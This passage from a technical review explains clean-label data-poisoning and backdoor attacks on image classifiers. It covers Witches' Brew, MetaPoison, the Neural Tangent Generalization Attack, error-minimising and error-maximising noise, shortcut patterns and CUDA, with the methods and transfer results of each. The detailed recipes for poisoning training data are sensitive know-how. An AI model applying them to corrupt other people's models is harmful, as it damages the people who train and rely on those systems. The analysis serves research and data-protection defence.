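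Geiping and colleagues' attack needs only the poisoned pictures and one trained network for each update of the poison. They estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days on a graphics processor to poison ImageNet for an 18-layer ResNet, while their attack took less than four hours. With 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned at a perturbation budget of 8/255, it succeeded 80% of the time against newly trained 18-layer ResNets.

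Their test of data augmentation comes close to isolating the effect of one missing piece of knowledge. On CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 1% and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack always succeeded when the victim used no augmentation. When the victim used random crops and flips that the attacker had ignored, success fell to 32.5%. It rose back to 91% when the attacker also applied random crops and flips while designing the poison. The attacker needed to know only what kind of augmentation to expect, not which crops the victim would draw, and most image classifiers use similar augmentation.

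Missing data did little to weaken the attacks. In a small test on ImageNet, with five runs per case, Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the victim's training set, including poisoned pictures, and the attack still worked in all five runs. It worked in four when the surrogate had also trained on only half of the data. With 70% removed, it worked in three. In Huang and colleagues' tests of MetaPoison, 500 pictures picked at random from a poisoned set of 5,000 did slightly better than 500 designed together. These results would reassure the archive, which cannot control which of its photographs a scraper keeps.

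### Attacking Google's AutoML

Both groups also attacked Google Cloud AutoML, which hides almost everything from its customers except the data.

Huang and colleagues designed poisoned dog images on the 20-layer ResNet, uploaded CIFAR-10 with those images included, and checked whether the resulting models classified certain birds as dogs. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of attacks succeeded. They trained 20 models at each poisoning rate, so this means only a few successes.

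Geiping and colleagues uploaded a version of ImageNet in which they had poisoned 0.1% of the pictures, using an 18-layer ResNet as the surrogate. They raised the budget to 32/255, well above the usual limit for imperceptible changes. They wanted the service to label the target, a picture of an otter, as a Labrador retriever. In five training runs, the false label was always among the model's top five guesses but came first only once.

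Hiding everything from the attacker at once greatly weakened both attacks but did not stop them. The tests are too small to give a reliable success rate, and they cannot show which missing piece of knowledge mattered most.

### What changed under a common benchmark

These attacks are hard to compare because each group tested its own attack differently. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the original experiments, changed one part of the setup at a time, and ran 100 trials of each version with randomly chosen classes and targets.

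Small changes to the training setup had large effects on how often the attacks worked. Feature collision and Convex Polytope originally succeeded 92% and 88% of the time, on networks pretrained without augmentation and with Adam (a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight). Adding augmentation and a standard rescaling of the pixel values cut these rates to 42% and 37%. Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent then lowered Convex Polytope to 12%, or 19% according to the paper's main text, but raised feature collision to 51%. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with stochastic gradient descent are significantly harder to poison, but their figures support this only for Convex Polytope.

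These tests also don't quite measure the effect of missing knowledge, because the attacker apparently still had the victim's pretrained network. The drops therefore show that some networks are harder to poison even when the attacker can inspect them.

Dataset size also mattered. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 pictures to 50,000. Feature Collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. An attacker who knows the poisoning rate but not the size of the scraper's dataset could badly misjudge the chances of success.

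The perturbation budget was also a problem, because some of the supposedly clean-label pictures were visibly distorted, including a cat that was unrecognisable. When perturbations were limited to 8/255, feature collision's success rate dropped from 92% to 7%, while Convex Polytope's was 80%.

They also tested clean-label backdoors, which plant a small patch as a trigger. In one of these attacks, the attacker adds noise that makes the poisoned pictures hard to classify by their content, so the network learns to rely on the patch. The attack worked 86% of the time even though the surrogate and the victim had different architectures, so a clean-label backdoor can succeed without access to the victim model. With augmentation and rescaled pixel values, the same attack worked 1% of the time.

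A second type, the hidden trigger backdoor, uses feature collision to imitate a picture that carries the patch. It worked 69% of the time on an AlexNet. On a ResNet-18, it worked 18% of the time when the attacker's surrogate was apparently also a ResNet-18, and 2% when the surrogate was an AlexNet. Most of the drop from 69% to 2% came from the ResNet-18 being harder to poison, and the rest came from the attacker not knowing the victim's architecture.

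Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed standard tests with a budget of 8/255. In one, the victim freezes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and retrains its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. The strongest attack was Bullseye Polytope, a later variant of Convex Polytope. It succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the pretrained network and 8.5% when the victim used one of two other architectures. That is a far larger drop than a wrong architecture caused for StingRay.

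Using several surrogates recovered much of the success lost against unknown networks. With 250 poisoned pictures, feature collision designed on one surrogate worked 93% of the time against the known network and 17% of the time against the unknown ones. When it was designed on several architectures, those rates were 79% and 69%.

In the other standard test, victims train from scratch on all of CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned pictures. Only Witches' Brew succeeded more than 3% of the time on average. With an 18-layer ResNet as the surrogate, it succeeded 45% of the time on victims of the same type, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues report 36% for MobileNetV2 and the same figures for the other two. When they used six surrogates, two of each type, success on VGG11 rose from 8% to 35%. That attacker did not know which of the three architectures the victim used, but had surrogates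 of all three. The archive might be in a similar position today if the scraper picks a popular network, but would lose that advantage if the scraper used a new architecture.

### The cost of each item

More recent attacks on general accuracy suggest that missing some of this knowledge can weaken an attack only slightly. FUSE lost little effectiveness when the attacker assumed the wrong architecture, and Engstrom and colleagues' attack kept most of its effect when the victim used an unexpected training procedure. But the FUSE attacker altered every training picture, and Engstrom and colleagues' attacker could also change labels.

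The table gives success rates for targeted attacks. Rates, budgets and victims differ between rows, so a larger drop in one row does not prove that that piece of knowledge matters more.

| Missing item | Effect on success | What complicates the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | StingRay: 70% to 65–67%. Bullseye Polytope: 85% to 8.5% (Schwarzschild and colleagues). Witches' Brew: 45% to 8% on VGG11, or 35% with mixed surrogates (Geiping and colleagues) | Some architectures are harder to poison even when the attacker knows them |
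| Initialisation | MetaPoison: 100% with about 25 poisoned pictures when the attacker knows the starting network; 40–90% with 500 when the victim starts from random weights (Huang and colleagues) | The known network had already learned the task |
| Optimiser | MetaPoison: some loss after large changes in step size or batch size. Convex Polytope: 37% to 12% after a switch from Adam; feature collision: 42% to 51% | In the last two tests, the attacker apparently still knew the victim's network |
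| Augmentation | Witches' Brew: 100% to 32.5%, or 91% if the attacker plans for it | The attacker has to expect the right kind of augmentation |
| Data | StingRay on images: 70% to 62–69%; on malware: 50% to 21–29% (Suciu and colleagues) | The image attack had unusual control over the training batches |
| Features | StingRay on images: 70% to 63–71%; on malware: 50% to 3–12% | An attacker can normally see every pixel of a photograph |

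## How did the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack work without the victim's gradients?

Yuan and Wu's attack replaces the victim's training with a formula, so an archive can avoid the bilevel problem and does not need to know which network a scraper will train. The formula comes from the theory of extremely wide networks and gives the average prediction they would make after a chosen amount of training, so the attacker does not have to train one. The attack follows the gradients of this formula instead of the victim's.

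### Predicting a network without training it

Take a network with a single output f(x), and suppose that its output for a training picture x′ is too high by an amount e. With a squared-error loss, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η e ∇f(x′), where η is the step size and ∇f(x′) lists how fast the output for x′ rises with each weight. The same step also changes the network's output for any other picture x, by about

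−η e k(x, x′), where k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The function k is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how strongly training on one picture changes the network's prediction for another, so it works as a similarity score specific to that network. For a network with two weights, if the gradients for the two pictures were (1, 2) and (2, 1), k would be 4. With η = 0.01 and e = 0.5, a training step on x′ would lower the output for x by 0.02.

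In an ordinary network, k depends on the random initial weights and changes during training, so it isn't much use for prediction. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) explains that this problem fades as the layers get wider. In a very wide network, each weight barely moves, and the output behaves like a linear function of the weights, though not of the picture. In the limit of infinite width, k becomes a fixed function that depends on the architecture and not on the random initial weights. One can calculate it layer by layer without building a network.

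With k fixed and a squared-error loss, there is a formula for the average prediction on held-out pictures after training for a time t:

predictions = K_V K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) Y

- Y is the table of training labels, with one row per picture. Each row has a 1 in the column for the correct class and 0 everywhere else.
- K is the table of similarities k between every pair of training pictures.
- K_V is the table of similarities between each held-out picture and each training picture.
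- t is the training time, roughly the number of steps of gradient descent.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves unchanged whatever it multiplies, and e^(−ηKt) is the matrix version of the exponential function.

The bracket measures how much the networks have learned by time t, starting at zero and approaching I after long training. K⁻¹ corrects for overlap between similar training pictures, and K_V carries the learned labels over to the held-out pictures.

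A single network's prediction also includes a term from its random initial output. This term averages to zero over all possible initialisations, and Yuan and Wu use only the average prediction, so their calculation doesn't need the victim's unknown starting weights.

A case with two training pictures shows the formula at work. Give a frog the label +1 and a truck the label −1, so that a positive prediction means "frog". Let each picture have a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.2 with the other, and let a held-out frog have a similarity of 0.6 with the training frog and 0.2 with the truck. The formula then reduces to

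prediction = (0.6 − 0.2) × 1.25 × (1 − e^(−0.8ηt)).

The prediction for the held-out frog is 0 before training, 0.28 when ηt is 1, and 0.5 after very long training, so the trained model correctly classifies it as a frog. If an attacker could alter the two training pictures, while keeping their correct labels, until those similarities were 0.4 and 0.45, the prediction after long training would be −0.06, and the model would classify the frog as a truck.

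### One maximisation instead of two

A real attacker can't set the similarities directly, but they depend on the pixels. Once the attacker adds the perturbations P to the training pictures, K and K_V become functions of P, while Y stays as it was. The attack is then

maximise V(predictions(P)) over P, with every entry of P between −ε and ε,

where V is the loss of those predictions on the held-out pictures. The inner optimisation has gone, and the trained weights w⋆ have gone with it. To get the gradient with respect to each colour value, the attacker differentiates through K_V, the inverse of K and the exponential. That is a lot of matrix arithmetic, but it doesn't involve going back through thousands of training steps.

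The attacker starts with a perturbation inside the budget, builds the two similarity tables from the altered pictures, and computes the predictions and their loss. The attacker then finds the slope of that loss for every colour value and moves each value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. After cutting any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit, the attacker rebuilds the tables and repeats the process.

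Yuan and Wu repeated this loop ten times. On CIFAR-10, each step changed a pixel value by 0.003, so ten steps in the same direction add up to 0.03, just within the budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

A single step can work about as well as ten, depending on the setting. In Yuan and Wu's supplement, one step of the full 8/255, using the convolutional surrogate, left an 18-layer ResNet with 32.46% accuracy at the best setting, compared with 33.29% after ten small steps. They conclude that the loss is smooth enough for the first gradient to point in a good direction. But on MNIST, with t at 512, a convolutional victim had 19.25% accuracy after the ten-step attack and 81.13% after the one-step version.

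### How far into training to aim

The attacker has to choose t, the point in the victim's training at which the poison should do the most damage. Yuan and Wu tried values of 1, 8, 64, 512, 4,096 and infinity.

Developers usually stop training when accuracy on their validation set stops improving, which is too early for poison that needs very long training to take effect. When Yuan and Wu simulated training with the formula, the attack with infinite t eventually did the most harm, but only after about a million steps. If t is too small, the formula describes networks that have hardly begun to learn, which may not resemble the victim's trained model.

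The choice of t also changes how the noise looks. The formula splits the training labels into patterns, each with its own learning speed λ, and by time t the networks have learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ηλt) of each. (In the frog-and-truck example, λ is 0.8.) At small t they have learned only the fast patterns, so the poison can't exploit the others. Yuan and Wu observed that small values of t gave simple, smooth noise and large ones gave fine-grained noise, which fits earlier findings that networks learn coarse patterns first. Their code page shows some poisoned ImageNet photographs in which only the hue has noticeably changed.

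### Why the pictures are altered together

In Yuan and Wu's attack, K links every training picture to every other, so the best change to one depends on the changes to the rest. The Return Favor Attack instead computes the noise for each picture from only that picture and a fixed set of bad weights.

This might help because small changes to two pictures can reinforce each other, as the two-picture example shows. The factor of 1.25 came from the similarity of 0.2 between the training frog and the training truck. If the attacker also raised that similarity to 0.6, the factor would become 2.5, and the wrong prediction for the held-out frog would double from −0.06 to −0.125.

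But K has an entry for every pair of pictures. For 40,000 pictures, that is 1.6 billion entries, or 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the time needed to invert K grows with the cube of the number of pictures. Yuan and Wu therefore split the training set into blocks and attack each one separately, as if the victim would train on that block alone. Ten blocks of 4,000 need about a hundredth of the arithmetic of one block of 40,000, and the attacker can process them on different machines.

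To measure the effect of the splitting, Yuan and Wu varied the block size on CIFAR-10 with their fully connected surrogate. The accuracies and the time per block below are theirs. The last column is that time multiplied by the number of blocks in 40,000 pictures.

| Block size | ResNet-18 accuracy (%) | DenseNet-121 accuracy (%) | Time per block | Estimated total on one machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
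| 1 | 89.78 | 91.14 | 5.8 seconds | 64 hours |
| 100 | 80.34 | 83.81 | 16.8 seconds | 1.9 hours |
| 1,000 | 49.61 | 58.40 | 3.5 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 4,000 | 39.68 | 47.36 | 34 minutes | 5.7 hours |

Nearly all of the damage comes from computing the changes jointly. When each block holds a single picture, the ResNet's accuracy is only about two points below the 91.92% it reaches when trained on clean data. Accuracy was still falling at a block size of 4,000, so larger blocks might do more harm if the attacker had enough memory.

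The estimated totals also explain why the paper lists 34 minutes for this attack in a table but five hours in the text. The 34 minutes is the time for one maximisation, and the attacker has to solve one for each block. The main paper says that Yuan and Wu held back 15% of the training pictures, but their supplement gives 10,000, or 20%, for CIFAR-10. The 20% figure leaves 40,000 pictures to poison, or ten blocks, which would take 340 minutes. *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023), which presents a faster way to make data unlearnable, reports 5.2 hours for the same attack on the same model of graphics processor. It lists 0.4 hours for the error-minimising noise from *Unlearnable Examples*, so Yuan and Wu's attack is fast only by comparison with DeepConfuse.

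If this reading is right, blocks of one picture are the slowest option, presumably because each block has some fixed overhead. The trade-off between speed and damage that Yuan and Wu describe would then begin only at blocks of about 100.

### Why the poison might transfer

Yuan and Wu give several reasons to expect the poison to work on networks the attacker knows nothing about. One is that the attack averages over random initial weights, as MetaPoison did on a smaller scale with its 24 surrogates.

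"Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks" also argues from the universal approximation theorem that its surrogates can "cover" victims with any weights and architecture. The theorem is that a wide enough network, given the right weights, can represent practically any function. The claim about surrogates seems too strong, because the attack depends on what networks actually learn from particular pictures, and a ResNet may learn something quite different from a wide network of another type.

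Yuan and Wu also argue that wider surrogates have a smoother loss. This argument is better than their other one, and it fits what Demontis and colleagues found with simpler models. Yuan and Wu measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the training images, using fully connected networks with 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer and convolutional networks with 16 to 512 channels. The curvature became more even as the networks got wider, which they interpret as a smoother loss. They then extrapolate to infinite width.

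A further test used one surrogate to design the poison, then used the formula again to simulate victims with 1,200 combinations of depth and initial-weight variance. The poison worked well across them. But these simulated victims were also infinitely wide and fully connected, and the test used only 512 training pictures to save time, so the result is weak evidence of how well the poison would work on a ResNet.

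Hapuarachchi and Xiong note that Tsilivis and Kempe's NTK-based evasion attack also transfers well between models. They suggest that the kernel may partly explain why both attacks transfer, which is plausible but untested.

Whatever makes the poison transfer, the surrogate can't be an accurate model of how a ResNet learns. Yuan and Wu's fully connected surrogate closely follows a real fully connected network on both clean and poisoned data, but such a network reaches only 49.57% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, while an 18-layer ResNet reaches 91.92%. Poison designed on the surrogate still ruined the ResNet. Lee and colleagues found that their linear approximation closely matched real networks of practical size, including a wide type of ResNet, but their guarantee holds only for small enough step sizes and is exact only at infinite width. They also mention a rival view that infinitely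 wide networks may be too simple to tell us much about realistic ones.

### The tests

Yuan and Wu tested the attack on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and on two ImageNet classes, bulbuls (a kind of songbird) and jellyfish, with a budget of 0.1. They poisoned every training picture and averaged each result over five runs.

The convolutional surrogate represented networks with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. For the Return Favor Attack and DeepConfuse, Yuan and Wu used finite networks with the same layouts as their own two surrogates.

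The gray-box victims had the same architectures as the surrogates used by the competing attacks, while the black-box victims had different ones, including the ResNet, the DenseNet and a fully connected network with a different nonlinearity.

The table shows percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images when every attack used its convolutional surrogate. The columns from t = 1 onwards show results for Yuan and Wu's attack. The convolutional victim is the gray-box case.

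| Victim | No poison | Return Favor | DeepConfuse | t = 1 | t = 8 | t = 64 | t = 512 | t = 4,096 | t = ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 78.12 | 73.80 | 44.84 | 41.17 | 40.52 | 42.28 | 47.64 | 48.19 | 65.59 |
| Fully connected | 49.57 | 41.31 | 32.59 | 28.84 | 28.81 | 29.00 | 26.51 | 25.20 | 33.50 |
| Fully connected, other nonlinearity | 54.55 | 46.87 | 35.06 | 32.77 | 32.11 | 33.05 | 31.06 | 30.06 | 38.47 |
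| ResNet-18 | 91.92 | 89.54 | 41.10 | 34.74 | 33.29 | 34.92 | 44.75 | 52.51 | 81.45 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.71 | 90.50 | 54.99 | 43.54 | 37.79 | 40.02 | 50.17 | 59.57 | 83.16 |

With its best value of t, Yuan and Wu's attack did more damage to every victim than the Return Favor Attack or DeepConfuse. The Return Favor Attack hardly affected the two modern networks, which fits the suspicion that it needs a victim with frozen features. DeepConfuse came much closer to matching Yuan and Wu's attack, but on the ResNet it fell about eight points short, which is several times the variation between runs.

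Someone who scraped the pictures and trained a model on them might not notice anything wrong during training. In the example on the code page, a DenseNet reaches nearly 100% accuracy on the poisoned training pictures but about 37% on the test set.

Using a surrogate of the same type as the victim did not always produce the strongest attack. The convolutional victim's accuracy fell to 40.52% with the convolutional surrogate, but to 36.05% with the fully connected one. Yuan and Wu suggest that the two surrogates are more alike than one would expect from their names. They left out pooling layers (which summarise neighbouring values) because computing the kernel would have taken too much computation, and without a final averaging layer an infinitely wide convolutional network behaves much like a fully connected one.

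On MNIST, the attack lowered the convolutional victim's accuracy from 99.49% to 15.64%, while DeepConfuse lowered it to 46.21%. Some fully connected victims classified fewer than 3% of the digits correctly, well below the 10% expected from guessing, so they had learned to predict wrong labels, as Feng and colleagues' digit classifier had.

The attack was weaker on ImageNet, where the ResNet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 76.4%. Guessing would score 50%, since there were only two classes. The attack removed about 47% of the ResNet's accuracy above the guessing rate on ImageNet and about 72% on CIFAR-10, even though the ImageNet budget was three times as large. The ImageNet test set also appears to be the one Feng and colleagues used, which has only 100 pictures, so the ImageNet scores are uncertain by about four points.

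DeepConfuse did poorly in this comparison, leaving the ResNet with 92.8% accuracy. But when Feng and colleagues attacked the same two classes with the same budget, their classifier's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%. They used a different surrogate and a victim that matched it, and their results varied a lot between runs. Still, the difference suggests that Yuan and Wu's setup understated how well DeepConfuse can work on these images.

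This affects the headline figure in Yuan and Wu's conference slides, that their attack is 107.7% more effective than its rivals. That figure is the average of the attack's advantages on MNIST (57.4%), CIFAR-10 (45.6%) and ImageNet (220%). The ImageNet advantage is so large mainly because the best rival achieved so little there.

The review by Hapuarachchi and Xiong wrongly dates the attack to 2018. Yuan and Wu presented it in July 2021, and it relies on theory that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. The review also wrongly states that the attack beat DeepConfuse and the Return Favor Attack only in the black-box tests. It beat both in the gray-box tests too, on all three datasets, wherever Yuan and Wu report a result for the rival. On CIFAR-10, their attack harmed the gray-box victim more than DeepConfuse did at t = 1, 8 and 64, and DeepConfuse did more harm only at larger values of t.

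### What a blind attacker would have achieved

The 33.29% figure for the ResNet is the best of six attempts. According to their code page, Yuan and Wu chose the best t "according to the empirical results". An archive can't do that because it never sees the scraper's results.

Yuan and Wu propose that the attacker simulate training with the formula and find the t that does the most damage before a developer would stop training. This worked for the fully connected victim, whose stopping point matched the simulation. With a fully connected surrogate, the best t was 4,096 for that victim and 64 for the ResNet. Yuan and Wu think convolutional networks need a smaller t because these networks learn from images more efficiently.

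On CIFAR-10, a bad guess need not weaken the attack much. An archive that always used the convolutional surrogate and t = 8 would have come within four percentage points of the best result for every victim in the table. With t = 4,096 instead, the ResNet would have kept 52.51% accuracy and the DenseNet 59.57%, and DeepConfuse would have been the better attack on both.

The best t for CIFAR-10 was not the best for ImageNet. With the convolutional surrogate, the ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet was 89.2% at t = 8, the best value for CIFAR-10, and 76.4% at t = 1. The best value against the DenseNet was 64. An archive with a new collection of photographs would have to test several values on networks it trained itself, and hope that the scraper's network behaves like one of them.

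The advantage over DeepConfuse also depends on large blocks. Yuan and Wu write that their attack overtakes DeepConfuse at a block size of about 1,000. Their figures support this for the fully connected victims, but at that size the ResNet still had 49.61% accuracy and the DenseNet 58.40%, both higher than under DeepConfuse. Against those two networks, the attack pulled ahead only with blocks of 4,000.

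DeepConfuse also transferred, so the NTK was not essential for transfer. Its clearest advantage is speed. On CIFAR-10 it also did more damage than DeepConfuse when t was reasonable and the blocks were large.

The attacker still needs the training pictures, their labels and a large set of clean pictures, but doesn't have to see the whole training set at once. Yuan and Wu poisoned all 40,000 training pictures, computing the noise for each block of 4,000 without using the other 36,000, and the combined poison still worked. Several owners could perhaps poison their collections separately and get a similar result, as long as the scraper used nothing else.

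## Is the attack still hard when the attacker controls all the data?

An archive that can alter every picture the scraper will train on may not need to estimate the hypergradient, whether with the neural tangent kernel or any other method. Since 2021, several groups have ruined networks they knew nothing about using much simpler methods, some of which use no model at all. These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that black-box clean-label attacks are hard.

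### Noise that makes the pictures too easy

Huang and colleagues designed their error-minimising noise to lower the training loss, instead of raising the loss on clean pictures. With w for the network's weights, P for the perturbations and T for the training loss, as before, the problem is:

minimise T(w, P) over both w and P, with every entry of P between −ε and ε.

In the original bilevel problem, the attacker wants the victim's training to go wrong, so the attacker has to work out how training will respond to each change. Here the noise and the training both lower the same loss, and the attacker can simply alternate between them:

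1. Train a surrogate for a few steps on the noisy pictures.
2. Freeze it, and adjust the noise on each picture to lower the surrogate's loss for the correct label.
3. Repeat until the surrogate gets almost all the noisy pictures right.

Computing the noise takes only ordinary gradients. A victim that starts from new random weights has a high loss even on the noisy pictures, so it must learn something to bring the loss down, and what it learns doesn't work on clean pictures. The intuition that a network has nothing to learn from a picture with almost no loss, because the gradient is almost zero, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

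The noise came from a single ResNet-18 but worked on other networks. On CIFAR-10, it left a VGG-11 with 29.00% accuracy, a ResNet-50 with 18.89% and a DenseNet-121 with 20.25%, compared with 91% to 95% after clean training. A class-wise version, which adds one shared pattern to every picture in a class, left all the tested networks with accuracy between 13% and 17%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it left them with about 3% or less.

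The attacker doesn't need to design class-wise noise on the pictures it will protect. Huang and colleagues designed noise on ImageNet, matched each CIFAR-10 class to a similar-looking ImageNet class, and added the noise to CIFAR-10. Three different networks fell to around 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. In another test, they used photographs of 100 people to design noise for a separate collection of more than 10,000 people. A network trained on the noisy faces could barely tell whether two photographs showed the same person. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.9975 after training on clean faces.

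Random noise could also work if every picture in a class had the same noise. But the network learned useful things for about the first 15 passes through the data, so a victim who stopped training early would have avoided most of the damage.

### Noise that makes the pictures look like something else

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, trained a surrogate on clean pictures, froze it, and changed each training picture to raise the surrogate's loss for the correct label. An evasion attack alters its inputs in the same way. They then published the altered pictures as training data, with the correct labels. There is no bilevel problem because the surrogate never changes.

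The poisoner in these experiments didn't know the victim's architecture, initialisation or training routine. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, five kinds of victim had between 6.11% and 10.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With four other surrogates with ordinary training, no victim's accuracy exceeded 24%.

Most of these results are below the 10% that guessing would give, so the victims had learned something false. This happens because the noise contains real features of the wrong class. In a variant of the attack, Fowl and colleagues altered every frog picture so that the surrogate classified it as a truck. A victim trained on these pictures learns to associate faint truck features with the label "frog", and then classifies clean trucks as frogs. As this explanation predicts, the victims confused the same classes as the attacked surrogate. Also, when the researchers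 gave the altered pictures the surrogate's labels, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 6.25% to about 76%.

On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes and over a million pictures, this variant reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%. When the attack did not choose a wrong class for each picture, accuracy fell only to 36.63%, perhaps because the noise pushed most pictures towards a few classes. The surrogate was also a ResNet-18, so the ImageNet test does not show whether the attack transfers between architectures.

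The choice of surrogate can still ruin the attack. When Fowl and colleagues used a surrogate trained to resist evasion attacks, the victims kept 78% to 86% accuracy. For evasion, however, *Defense That Attacks* found that such surrogates made attacks transfer better. The 6.25% figure also somewhat overstates how well the untargeted attack usually works, because the result depends on the random noise the attack starts from, and Fowl and colleagues report one of their better poisoned datasets. An owner with clean pictures could make the same selection by training a few victim models of their own.

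Huang and colleagues had found a few months earlier that error-maximising noise did not stop a network from learning when each picture had its own noise. They used 20 small steps to make the noise for each picture, while Fowl and colleagues used 250. The number of steps may partly explain why the noise failed, since a ResNet-18 reached 76.35% accuracy with a cruder one-step method but 16.53% when the noise was made in 50 steps.

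### The shortcut account

Lowering the loss and raising it both work, which is odd. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for something that the different kinds of noise have in common. They took the noise without the pictures, gave each piece its picture's label, and trained a linear model, the simplest kind of classifier, to predict the labels.

The linear model reached 100% accuracy when fitted to the noise from DeepConfuse, the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack, the error-minimising method and the error-maximising variant with chosen wrong classes. It reached 91.5% on ordinary error-maximising noise. Noise that a linear model can classify this well is called linearly separable. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the model reached only 49.9%.

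Yu and colleagues concluded that the attacks work by creating shortcuts, which are easy patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in real use. A natural example is a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the grass is missing. Poisoned pictures of frogs all contain "frog noise", which is easier to learn than what frogs look like, and clean test pictures don't contain it.

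A classifier can easily detect a pattern that people can't see. Suppose every frog picture has the same random pattern, which raises or lowers each of the picture's 3,072 colour values by 8/255. A detector can add the values that the pattern raises and subtract the ones it lowers. The pattern's small changes then add up to 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. The content of the picture mostly cancels out, contributing only about 14 in either direction if colour values typically differ from their average by 0.25.

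This account explains why the attacker can skip the bilevel problem. The attacker doesn't have to predict the victim's final weights or compute how they respond to each pixel, and only has to add a pattern that most networks will learn sooner than the content of the pictures. It also explains why control of all the data matters so much, since a fully poisoned training set contains no pictures for which the shortcut fails.

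### Patterns that need no surrogate

If shortcuts are enough, the attacker can invent them. Yu and colleagues generated synthetic noise without looking at any pictures. For each class, they picked a different corner of a many-dimensional cube and drew random points around it, one for each picture. They repeated each number in a point across an 8-by-8 block of pixels, cropped the result to the size of the picture and scaled down its values. The noise therefore differs from picture to picture but clusters by class.

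Generating this noise for CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for either error-minimising or error-maximising noise. It reduced accuracy to 13.5% for a ResNet-18, 10.6% for a DenseNet-121 and 28.3% for a VGG-11. On 100 ImageNet classes, the accuracy of four networks fell from 79–83% on clean data to between 10.7% and 14.7%.

CUDA, by Sadasivan and colleagues, blurs the pictures instead of adding noise, using a different random filter for each class. To check whether the victim network had learned to recognise the filters, they blurred the test pictures with the filters of the wrong classes. Accuracy was 2.53%, far below guessing, because the network was mostly classifying the pictures by their blur.

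*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) changes one pixel in each picture, using the same position and colour throughout a class. The attacker searches each class for a pixel where this change makes a consistent difference. Unlike the other noise, the change can be large and is not limited to 8/255. In 2025, Chen, Xu and colleagues combined blurring with single-pixel changes. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe the result as comparable to the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack.

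Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, used noise in which each value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule. A version in one dimension shows the idea. Let the rule for frogs be that each number is 0.75 times the last one plus 0.25 times the one before. Starting from 4 and 8, the next numbers are 7 and 7.25. A filter that computes

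0.25 × first + 0.75 × second − third

gives exactly zero on any three neighbouring numbers in this sequence. If the rule for trucks is twice the last number minus the one before, 4 and 8 lead to 12, and the frog filter gives −5. A network can therefore recognise frog noise by checking where the frog filter gives zero.

The real attack computes each noise value from eight neighbours in a 3-by-3 window, with a different rule for each class and colour channel. The first values are random, so no two pictures have the same noise. Convolutional networks are built from small filters like this. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer network by hand so that it classified the noise perfectly.

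They used the same ten sets of rules to poison CIFAR-10, as well as a set of house-number photographs and a set of larger photographs, and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to between 7% and 12% on each. On CIFAR-10, five other convolutional networks scored between 9% and 15%, and a vision transformer scored 19.66%. The transformer result surprised them because they had designed the noise to target convolutions.

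The table shows what an attacker needs in order to design each kind of change.

| Attack | Surrogate | Other requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error-minimising noise | Yes, trained together with the noise | Labelled pictures, or similar ones for the class-wise version |
| Error-maximising noise | Yes, trained on clean pictures | Labelled pictures |
| Synthetic noise | No | Labels and picture size |
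| Autoregressive noise | No | Labels and picture size |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | No | Labelled pictures |
| CUDA | No | Labels |

None of the attacks in the table requires knowledge of the victim's architecture, weights or optimiser. The abstract of the autoregressive paper states that earlier methods need to know the target architecture, but the paper's own tests contradict this. Error-minimising and error-maximising noise from a ResNet-18 transferred to all the other convolutional networks, though the transformer kept about 41% accuracy. Every attack does need the labels. An archive that poisoned its pictures using species labels would risk the attack failing if the scraper classified them by photographer instead.

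### What the shortcut account leaves out

Linear separability isn't sufficient for an attack to succeed, although Yu and colleagues argue that it is. The pattern also has to be one that the victim's architecture learns easily and that survives the victim's augmentation. When Yu and colleagues left out the blocks in their own experiments and generated a separate number for every pixel, the noise was still linearly separable, but victims that used random crops and flips kept high accuracy. In the autoregressive study, class-wise random noise, which has one pattern per class and is as separable as noise can be, reduced a ResNet-18 to 18.45% accuracy. But a VGG-19 kept 81.98% and an EfficientNet 86.89%.

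Linear separability isn't necessary either. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives autoregressive noise as the counterexample. This noise isn't linearly separable because its random starting values are as likely to be negative as positive, so any piece of frog noise is as likely as the same noise with all its signs reversed. A linear model adds up weighted pixel values, so if the first piece raises its score for "frog", the reversed piece lowers the score by the same amount. A filter that detects zeros still works, because reversing the signs leaves zero unchanged.

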